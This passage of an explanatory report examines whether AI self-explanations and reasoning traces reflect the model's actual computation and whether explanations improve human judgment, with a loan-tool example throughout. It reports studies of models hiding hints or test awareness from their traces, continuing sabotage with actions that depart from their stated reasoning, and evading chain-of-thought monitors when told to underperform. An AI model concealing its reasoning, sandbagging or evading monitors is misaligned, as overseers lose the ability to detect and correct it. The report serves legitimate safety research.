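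Even for developers, attributions are much more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for ruling them out. In the debt example, debt had an attribution of zero even though the model's output depended strongly on it, so a zero for postcode would not show that a model ignores postcode. Studies cited by Krishna and colleagues have also shown that it is possible to build a biased model whose attributions don't reveal the bias. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses postcode would do better to change the postcode on many real applications and see which decisions change.

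## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A loan tool built on a language model needs no LIME or SHAP to produce reasons, because it can write them itself. The officer might see any of four texts about the same recommendation:

- the raw reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers
- a summary of that trace, which another model typically writes for display
- a rationale, which the model adds after its answer, often in the same response
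- a reply to "how did you do that?", which the model writes only if she asks

All four can be equally fluent, but the order of writing matters. Every fragment that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so words in the trace can change the answer. The model writes a rationale after the answer, too late to change it, and gives reasons to fit whatever recommendation it has just made.

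Anyone can get a rationale from a chatbot by asking for one, but access to the model's reasoning varies. People who run a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek R1, can read the whole reasoning trace. Customers who connect their software to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra get summaries, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that even these were often missing when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model. Outside evaluators sometimes get more access. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR (2026) ten business days of access to the model "with visible reasoning".

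### Asking a model how it added two numbers

The clearest test of premise E1 for a model's reply to "how did you do that?" uses an addition problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced which activations led to which as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic had released in October 2024, calculated 36 + 59. They found two paths running in parallel.

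One path estimated the sum's rough size by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other path found only the last digit, by looking up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the sum in conversation and asked it to explain briefly how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. When the researchers traced the model's answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before, not the method it had described.

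The reply is partly right, since the model did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, as many people do. But the model didn't carry the 1. It took the first digit from its estimate, so its errors can have a different cause. Someone using the school method gets 85 by forgetting to carry. In the simplified two-path account, the model gets 85 if its estimate slips from 92 to 89, because 85 is then closer than 95. A user who believed the reply would look for a carrying error instead of a bad estimate.

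The component for "6 plus 9" also became active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. Few people would mention addition when explaining how they completed a citation.

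Other models also add differently from schoolchildren. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating positions on it.

The addition case shows that a model's explanation of itself can differ from its computation, but not that this is common. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

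### Why training leaves a gap

The model learned to add and to explain addition under different training pressures. Training adjusted its weights whenever it predicted a wrong sum, so any method that produced right sums would do, and combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit evidently worked. The training text also contained many explanations of addition, nearly all written by people who had learned to carry. To predict that text well, the model had to produce similar explanations.

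Ordinary training on text never compares a model's explanation of its computation with the computation itself. Suppose that during training a model had been inclined to continue "I got 95 by" with an accurate account of its own activations. The training passage would have described carrying the one instead, so training would have treated the accurate account as an error and adjusted the weights to make it less likely. Lindsey and colleagues draw the same distinction between learning to do something and learning to simulate explanations of it, and describe the result as a capability without "metacognitive" insight.

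This account implies that a model's self-explanations are accurate when the model happens to work the way people describe their own reasoning, but that their wording doesn't show whether it does. A loan model trained on thousands of credit reports written by people will attribute a refusal to debts and income. That could be true, but the model would write much the same explanation if something else had led to the refusal.

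### Reasons written after the answer

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, the model's rationale was largely right. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision, then said its reason was that the case pointed strongly to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

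Preeclampsia was not in the description, but activations representing it appeared inside the model before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. So the rationale was correct that the model had based its answer on preeclampsia.

The rationale left out that bile duct disorders had also been active as a competing diagnosis, and that the pregnancy had counted for far more than most of the symptoms. A doctor might want to know both. By the graded standard of Jacovi and Goldberg, the rationale was probably faithful enough for what Lindsey and colleagues call a textbook case. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. The difficulty for a doctor is that this rationale and the story about carrying the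 one read equally well, and telling them apart required examining the activations.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A raw trace has a better claim to E1 because the model writes it first. But the trace may leave out something that decided the answer, and researchers can check this without examining the model's internals. They ask a question with and without a hint, and see whether the hint changes the answer to the one it suggests. If it does, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

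A bank could test its own tool's explanations by running the same application twice, adding a branch manager's remark, "looks risky to me", the second time. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the explanation cites only existing debts, it has omitted the remark that changed the recommendation.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of these explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that are now long out of date. Some prompts included an answer suggested by the user, and others included worked examples in which the right option was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers while almost never mentioning the suggestion or the pattern.

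Those models wrote out steps only because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark attributed to a professor and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

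Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but on most tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

If traces mention an influence only 25% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention it gives almost no reassurance. Suppose the manager's remark decided 100 of 1,000 refusals, and 25 of those 100 traces mention it. The remark then decided 75 of the 975 refusals whose traces don't mention it. That is almost 8%, close to the 10% the bank would have estimated before reading any traces. If 90 of the 100 traces mentioned the remark, it would have decided only 10 of the 910 refusals whose traces didn't, or about 1%. At either rate, a trace that mentions the remark is a good reason to review the application again.

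Researchers have since made comparisons that don't depend on planted hints. Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, with tools that translate activations into words. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov reports that the activations contained signs that the model recognised a test, without any mention of this in its writing, in roughly 29% of sessions. That is a share of all test sessions, including any in which the model behaved as it would have anyway, so it isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' figure, which covers only cases where the hint changed the answer.

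Anthropic also tested what the model did when given a half-finished piece of work in which small actions had already undermined a research project. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that the later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When it did continue, its actions were also much more likely to depart from its written reasoning. Such a mismatch is worse than an omission because a reader of the trace would have expected different behaviour.

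Training can widen the gap between a model's reasoning trace and its actual reasoning if the training score depends on the trace. A model penalised for writing "the manager wants a refusal" can avoid the penalty by ignoring the manager, or by following the manager without writing it down. Developers therefore try to keep traces out of the scoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's traces to the scoring function. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the common name for a reasoning trace.) The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other Claude models. Nobody can tell from the traces alone how much the error changed them.

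### What a summary can lose

For a summary to be faithful, the trace has to include what drove the answer, and the summary has to keep it. If the manager's remark appears in the trace in 25% of the relevant cases, and the summary keeps it in 80% of those, the officer learns of it in only 20% of the relevant cases. Summaries drop detail by design, and a remark that takes up one line of a long trace is easily dropped.

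When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing. The institute had intended to use the summaries to monitor the model's reasoning during such tests. OpenAI reports the institute's warning that the gaps could undermine this monitoring if they persist in deployment.

### When the writing is part of the work

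The hint experiments are weak evidence against traces in general, because following a hint takes no working out. A model can leave the hint out of its trace without doing worse on the task, but on harder tasks, leaving out steps can hurt its performance.

A standard language model produces each fragment of text by passing activations through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares this to a child using scratch paper, who no longer needs to hold a partial product in her head once she has written it down. On such problems the written reasoning is part of the computation, so deleting a line can make the answer wrong.

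*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns this into an argument that a developer could use to show a model is safe to deploy. The developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that a monitor, usually another AI model reading the trace, can detect any dangerous capability that writing makes possible. If both hold, the argument works even when the trace is incomplete, because the model can't use a dangerous capability without writing out the reasoning it requires.

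This argument requires less of the trace than E1 does, and it suits some worries better than others. A loan tool that checks whether a small firm can meet 36 monthly repayments probably has to write down its cash-flow figures, and an officer who reads them may spot one that is wrong. But a tool can penalise an applicant for her postcode or defer to a manager's remark without writing anything down, and the flaws that matter most in lending are often this simple. The argument is much stronger for the long, deliberate plans that alignment researchers have in mind.

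OpenAI tested the argument on Astra by giving the model a software task and a secret mathematics problem, whose answer it had to hide in the code. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) to solve each problem. It often solved them, but a monitor that checked its trace and actions for irrelevant mathematics always caught it. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot conceal reasoning that it has to write out.

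The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts the result but argues that OpenAI draws too strong a conclusion from it, because the monitor knew what to look for and mathematics is unusually hard to do without visible working. It also objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. In the loan case, a trace could contain an honest calculation of debt ratios that the model needs but omit the preference the model applies to them. Schulz's second step is meant to rule this out, but a test with mathematics problems doesn't show that it can be ruled out in general.

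### What models now do without writing

Schulz's first step depends on models being weak when they don't write out their reasoning, and in 2026 they became much better at working without it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can detect its misbehaviour.

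OpenAI uses recall to measure how well a monitor detects misbehavior. Researchers collect runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved, for example by cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution, and count how many a monitor flags. If it flags 80 of 100, recall is 80%. One monitor sees only the inputs and the reasoning trace, another sees only the inputs and actions, and a third sees everything. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. Like an officer's acceptance rate, recall needs to be read alongside a second number.

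Astra scored lower than Sol with the monitor that reads only the trace. This is partly because Astra writes less to do the same work, which gives the monitor less to read. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that even the monitor with full context did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths, and brevity can't explain a drop between outputs of equal length.

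Other tests measured abilities that would make a trace less informative:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its trace within a constraint it was given (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without writing (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
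| Deliberate wrong answers that a trace-only monitor catches, when the model has instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The first two rows concern how well a model can control its reasoning trace. A model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to keep something out of it. OpenAI had found earlier that reasoning models struggled to control their traces even when told they were being monitored, and considered this somewhat reassuring. Control still weakens as the trace gets longer.

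The minutes in the third row are the time people take to solve the competition problems, and they increase more than eightfold. This figure bears most directly on Schulz's argument because it changes how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write it down. The figure may be too high. The institute notes that Astra could have seen some of the problems in training and been partly remembering them. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that the expected figure, given Astra's general improvement, would have been between 5 and 9 minutes.

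For the last row, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When Astra was told only that its reasoning was monitored, the monitor caught about as much as when it wasn't told. Detection collapsed when Astra was explicitly instructed to avoid it. OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come largely from tests of this sort, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. The UK AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeds in evading it.

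Astra's traces are also harder to read. The institute could generally follow them but found them compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning. That is manageable for an official with access to raw traces and time to study them, but a loan officer who received the same text would have more trouble.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the trace. Like the mathematics test on Astra, this measures what the model can do without written reasoning, not how often a monitor misses something. The finding applies well beyond specialist users, because Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with added safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

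OpenAI and *Astra is hard to monitor* disagree about the cause of Astra's decline. OpenAI attributes it to greater capability, and denies that it trained against the traces or that a change in the model's design was responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater capability to explain. It points to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model run further steps internally before it writes anything, which Astra uses to a small extent. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without any of it passing through readable text. Redwood wants companies to disclose this kind of information. If OpenAI is right, disclosure will help less, because the decline will continue as models become more capable, whatever their design.

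OpenAI's monitors for Astra see the model's actions, such as the commands it runs, as well as its traces. Many harmful actions are visible whatever the trace contains. Seeing actions helps much less with a tool that only gives advice. In the multiple-choice test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate errors by either model, even though it could see their actions, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like any other wrong answer. The loan officer would likewise see no difference between a deliberately bad recommendation and a mistaken one.

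## Experiments on trust and accuracy when an AI explains itself

Premise E2 holds that reading an explanation improves a user's discernment. This is a claim about people, whereas faithfulness concerns the model. To test E2, researchers choose a tool whose mistakes they already know, give it to people, and compare which outputs those people accept with and without explanations.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight of the experiments on explanations that had seemed encouraging for years. The tasks ranged from predicting loan defaults to answering trivia questions, and in all eight experiments the AI would have done better with no human involved. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

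When a tool is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy. The loan officer without discernment made 12 more correct decisions per 100 this way. An experiment with such a tool therefore can't show whether an explanation helps people judge the answers or merely persuades them to accept more.

### A tool no better than its users

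Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that the AI and people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and kept about 100 per condition after screening. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, another did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the logic questions.

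For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words highlighted by LIME. No software at the time could write decent arguments for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, adapting a test-preparation book for the right answers and composing equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for every correct answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

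On all three tasks, people with AI advice were more accurate than both the AI and people who worked alone, but no form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence figure. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when LIME's highlights for the recommended answer were added.

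Overall accuracy barely changed on the beer reviews and the law questions, but people who saw an argument for the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they followed it more in both cases. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so these changes cancel out only if acceptance of the wrong answers rises by about five times as many percentage points as acceptance of the right ones. So if the averages reflect a real effect, people who saw an argument were worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones on the beer reviews.

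The paper's abstract states that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness", but book reviews were an exception, because people who saw the explanation did 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews themselves, so they learned to discount its advice. They could learn this quickly because the software told them after every answer whether they had been right, which a loan officer, for example, may wait years to find out.

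Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked. In that sample, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the reviews faster. This saves time but does not help people judge whether the AI is right, and someone who reads only the highlighted words is likely to miss whatever the AI missed.

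Later evidence from many more experiments is no more favourable to E2. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

### Written rationales in a real competition

Highlighted words are less persuasive than a fluent paragraph of reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested such paragraphs in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject an entry. Each screener worked without AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

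An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the set-up in more detail. The entries came from a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, and the recommendations came from GPT-4. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of the three conditions and had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each entry. The rationales were about 200 words long.

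| What screeners saw | Agreed with GPT-4 overall | Agreed when it recommended rejection | Agreed when it recommended passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | 38% | 78% |
| Recommendation only | 73% | about 60% | 88% |
| Recommendation and rationale | 75% | about 65% | 88% |

The first row shows how often unaided screeners made the same decision as GPT-4. The recommendation alone accounts for most of the rise in agreement. Adding a rationale raised overall agreement by only two percentage points, and the increase came from rejections. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with it. That figure is close to the percentage-point gap between having AI advice and having none, and does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

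When GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to review, screeners who saw a rationale followed the advice 12 points more often than those who didn't. The rationale made no significant difference when the rejection was on a matter of fact, such as whether a prototype existed. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts. A screener can check the application for a prototype, but she can judge an argument about overall quality only against her own impression.

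Agreement with GPT-4 measures only how much screeners relied on it. Funding applications have no known correct answer, so Lane and colleagues judged the screeners' decisions by comparing them with those of experts who had evaluated the entries in depth. In the 2025 paper, screeners in both AI conditions made better decisions than those who worked alone, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations. Rationales also appeared to lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

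Press reports on a newer version of the paper made a stronger claim. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, writes that people may make worse decisions with AI systems that explain themselves than with systems that only give a recommendation. The sentence Wright quotes from the paper is milder, stating that bare recommendations improve decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". On that account, adding a rationale cancels the benefit of the recommendation but doesn't leave people worse off than with no AI. In the 2025 version, the benefit remained when a rationale was added. In both versions, rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations.

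According to Wright, the newer version also found that rationales substantially increased wrongful rejections, in which screeners turned down entries that the expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same research, adds that rationales reduced the opposite error. In lending, the same shift would mean fewer bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. A bank that tracked only defaults would conclude that the rationales worked, because it would not see which refused applicants would have repaid.

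One result from the earlier paper weakly favours explanations. Screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected an entry on factual grounds, especially if they had a rationale to read. A rationale gives a careful reader specific statements to check. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more while looking for support, so the clicks don't show that the rationale caused the disagreement.

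### When users cannot work out the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who would have to depend on the explanation, so they recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Most participants could follow an explanation but didn't know enough to solve the problem themselves.

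Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct, earning 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by another model
- a one-sided rationale, for which the researchers told a different model to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was
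- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
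| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided rationales increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness", and only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation. The one-sided rationale increased acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but of right answers by 13.6.

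The answers people accepted were also most often wrong when they came without an explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them almost guessing when they saw only an answer. That is plausible, but participants who saw explanations had the same limited knowledge, so the result is also an argument for explanations.

The experiment is too small to establish E2, although the figures in the table support it for every kind of explanation tested. With 25 people judging four right and four wrong answers each, every acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of a few points between two rows could easily be chance. Discernment is even less certain because it combines two such rates. The difference in discernment between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and the largest difference in the table is 15. Palod and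 colleagues report percentages without significance tests.

The two-sided explanation differed from the others in that people who saw it accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people with no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. We would expect this result from an explanation that informs people without persuading them. However, Bansal and colleagues had earlier given some groups the case for the runner-up answer as well as for the recommended one, and found no significant gain in accuracy with about 100 people in each condition instead of 25.

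The best explanation also depends on how accurate the tool is. In this experiment the AI was right half the time, and people were equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided explanation, at 60.4%. If the loan officer accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, but her tool was right in 80 of 100 cases, she would make about 69 correct decisions with a trace, 68 with a one-sided rationale, 65 with a two-sided explanation and 57 with none. She would do better with the one-sided rationale than with the two-sided explanation because she would accept more of the tool's answers, even though her discernment would be lower. She would also accept more of the 20 wrong answers, about 12 with the one-sided rationale compared with 9 with the two-sided explanation. All four totals are below the 80 correct decisions she would make by accepting every answer.

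### More agreement or more errors caught

People's decisions can therefore improve either because they follow the AI more or because they catch more of its errors, and studies don't always report which. In a November 2026 experiment, appropriate reliance (following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong) rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the AI more, not because they caught more of its errors. The persuaded loan officer's decisions improved in the same way, though her trust was no more warranted than before.

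SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus, Lu Feng and Ayala Bloch counted how many of an AI's mistakes people caught. People caught 16.2% of the mistakes when the AI gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. "The Persuasion Paradox", the first version of their paper, argued that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in the AI and their reliance on it.

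In August 2026 the four researchers published a revision with a more neutral title. They kept both figures but reported that the differences in caught errors between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance would still produce differences this large about one time in eighteen. This result is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people, but it doesn't show that explanations are harmless. The researchers conclude in the revised abstract that "no single support strategy is universally effective", and SmarterArticles thinks the effect depends on whether readers can check an explanation.

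Kim and colleagues (2025) studied people's reliance on language models' answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, as in Bansal's experiment, but sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. A reader can use both without believing the explanation. She can check whether a source supports the answer, and she can notice that two statements contradict each other without knowing which is true.

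An organisation cannot easily test whether explanations improve its own staff's discernment. Suppose a bank uses a tool that is right 80% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in its officers' discernment, the bank would need more than 2,000 decisions with explanations and as many without, because only a fifth of the cases contain an error to catch. It would also need to know which recommendations were wrong, including recommendations to refuse.

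### What people report about explanations

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how it affects their decisions, so a survey is a poor substitute for an experiment, though much cheaper. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's assistance had helped them. On the beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence said it had, compared with 70% of those who also saw highlights chosen by a person, with the opposing case added when the AI was unsure. The figures were 49% and 65% on the book reviews, and 45% and 63% on the law questions, where written arguments replaced the highlights. On none of the three tasks was the group shown these explanations significantly more accurate than the group shown only the recommendation and confidence.

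For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also compared highlights chosen by a person with highlights chosen by LIME. More people found the human highlights useful (53% against 38% for beer, 50% against 40% for books), but their decisions were no better. So for these tasks, at least, the disappointing results can't be blamed on LIME's explanations being less convincing.

Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said it had in 83.0% of responses for the one-sided rationale, the highest share, and 56.5% for the reasoning trace, the lowest. But a separate model wrote the rationales, and it generated a case for whatever answer it was given, without access to how R1 had reached that answer. The reasoning trace came from R1 itself, before the answer. Participants were therefore most likely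 to report understanding the AI when they saw the explanation with the weakest grounds for being considered faithful.

These ratings also predict reliance poorly across interfaces. People accepted 66.0% of answers with the one-sided rationale and 64.5% with the trace, even though they found the rationale helpful more often, by over 26 percentage points. A bank that used a survey to choose between the two would pick the rationale, and would get about the same acceptance and possibly less discernment.

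Within a single condition, participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose trace they found helpful and only 35.6% of the others. But they judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). These percentages imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of the rest, so an unhelpful rating was a mild sign that the answer was wrong.

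This resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation marks when it is wrong. The trace may have helped people partly because it read worse when R1 was struggling, whether or not its content matched the computation. If so, a developer could remove that benefit by tidying up the text. People who saw the summary did have lower discernment than people who saw the full trace (15 points against 21), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

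Stated trust has similar problems. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and co-authors in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated answers equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful. They also cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, who found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Users could tell that answers marked 60% deserved less trust than answers marked 90%, but not which of those marked 60% were wrong.

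Explanations don't always raise trust, either. In a study presented at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, domain experts trusted a tool less after seeing its explanations. This drop was warranted if the explanations exposed real weaknesses that the recommendations alone would not have revealed, but if the tool was reliable, the experts would now overrule it too often. Trust ratings alone are not enough to tell which case applies, so the study doesn't establish that explanations improve decisions.

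### Who can use an explanation

Experts may react differently than non-experts to an AI's explanation because they can compare it with what they already know. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports on an experiment in which people diagnosed skin cancer with AI assistance. Non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

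DHInsights (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin lesions, sometimes with only an AI prediction and sometimes with additions such as an explanation written by a language model. The research indicates that adding explanations can do more harm than good in some situations. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border may well see one because the explanation led her to look for one, whereas a physician has seen many harmless moles with irregular borders and can consider whether this one is unusual.

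Expertise did not help the MIT Solve staff and reviewers, however, who followed GPT-4's rationales as readily as the students did, although they knew the competition far better. A physician can examine the evidence in a photograph of a lesion for herself, but a screener with two and a half minutes to decide whether an application is "good enough" has little besides a general impression, which a fluent argument can easily change. Expertise seems to protect people only when they have evidence to check and enough time to check it.

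Palod and colleagues found hints of the same pattern among people with no special training. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, explanations can plausibly help most when people can follow an argument but could not have produced it, although a bad argument can also mislead these people most easily.

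The evidence therefore supports only a limited version of E2. An explanation can help people catch an error if it makes a statement they can check against something else, such as a document, a source or their own observation. When people can't make that check, these experiments show little sign of a reliable gain in discernment, and acceptance rises much more often. Most participants were online workers or students doing unfamiliar tasks, so the evidence is weakest for experienced professionals with time to think, who are the users many companies have in mind when they add explanations to their tools.

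The loan officer can make some comparisons of this kind. If the tool explains a refusal with "existing debts are high relative to income", she can check the form and may find that the software counted a mortgage twice. She can't tell from the explanation whether that ratio predicts default among people like this applicant, and if it doesn't, the mistaken refusal will look as convincing as a correct one. The applicant can check the debts more easily because they are her own, but she is less able to judge the ratio because she has never seen anyone else's application.

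## Explanation designs that help people catch errors

The loan officer can catch the tool counting a mortgage twice by comparing one line of text with one line of a form, which takes a few seconds. Most explanations in the experiments offered no such quick check, so researchers who design AI tools around their users blame many of the disappointing results on poor design. They argue that an explanation should make a wrong answer easier to detect, and that much of the field has tried to describe the model instead.

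### Checking an answer for less effort than finding it

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on Bansal's experiment, generalized this view in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that the explanations let the person verify the AI's answer. Verifying saves effort only when it is easier than solving the task.

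Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person must either believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems of this kind. For example, colouring a large network with three colours so that no two neighbours match can take extremely long, but anyone can check a finished colouring link by link.

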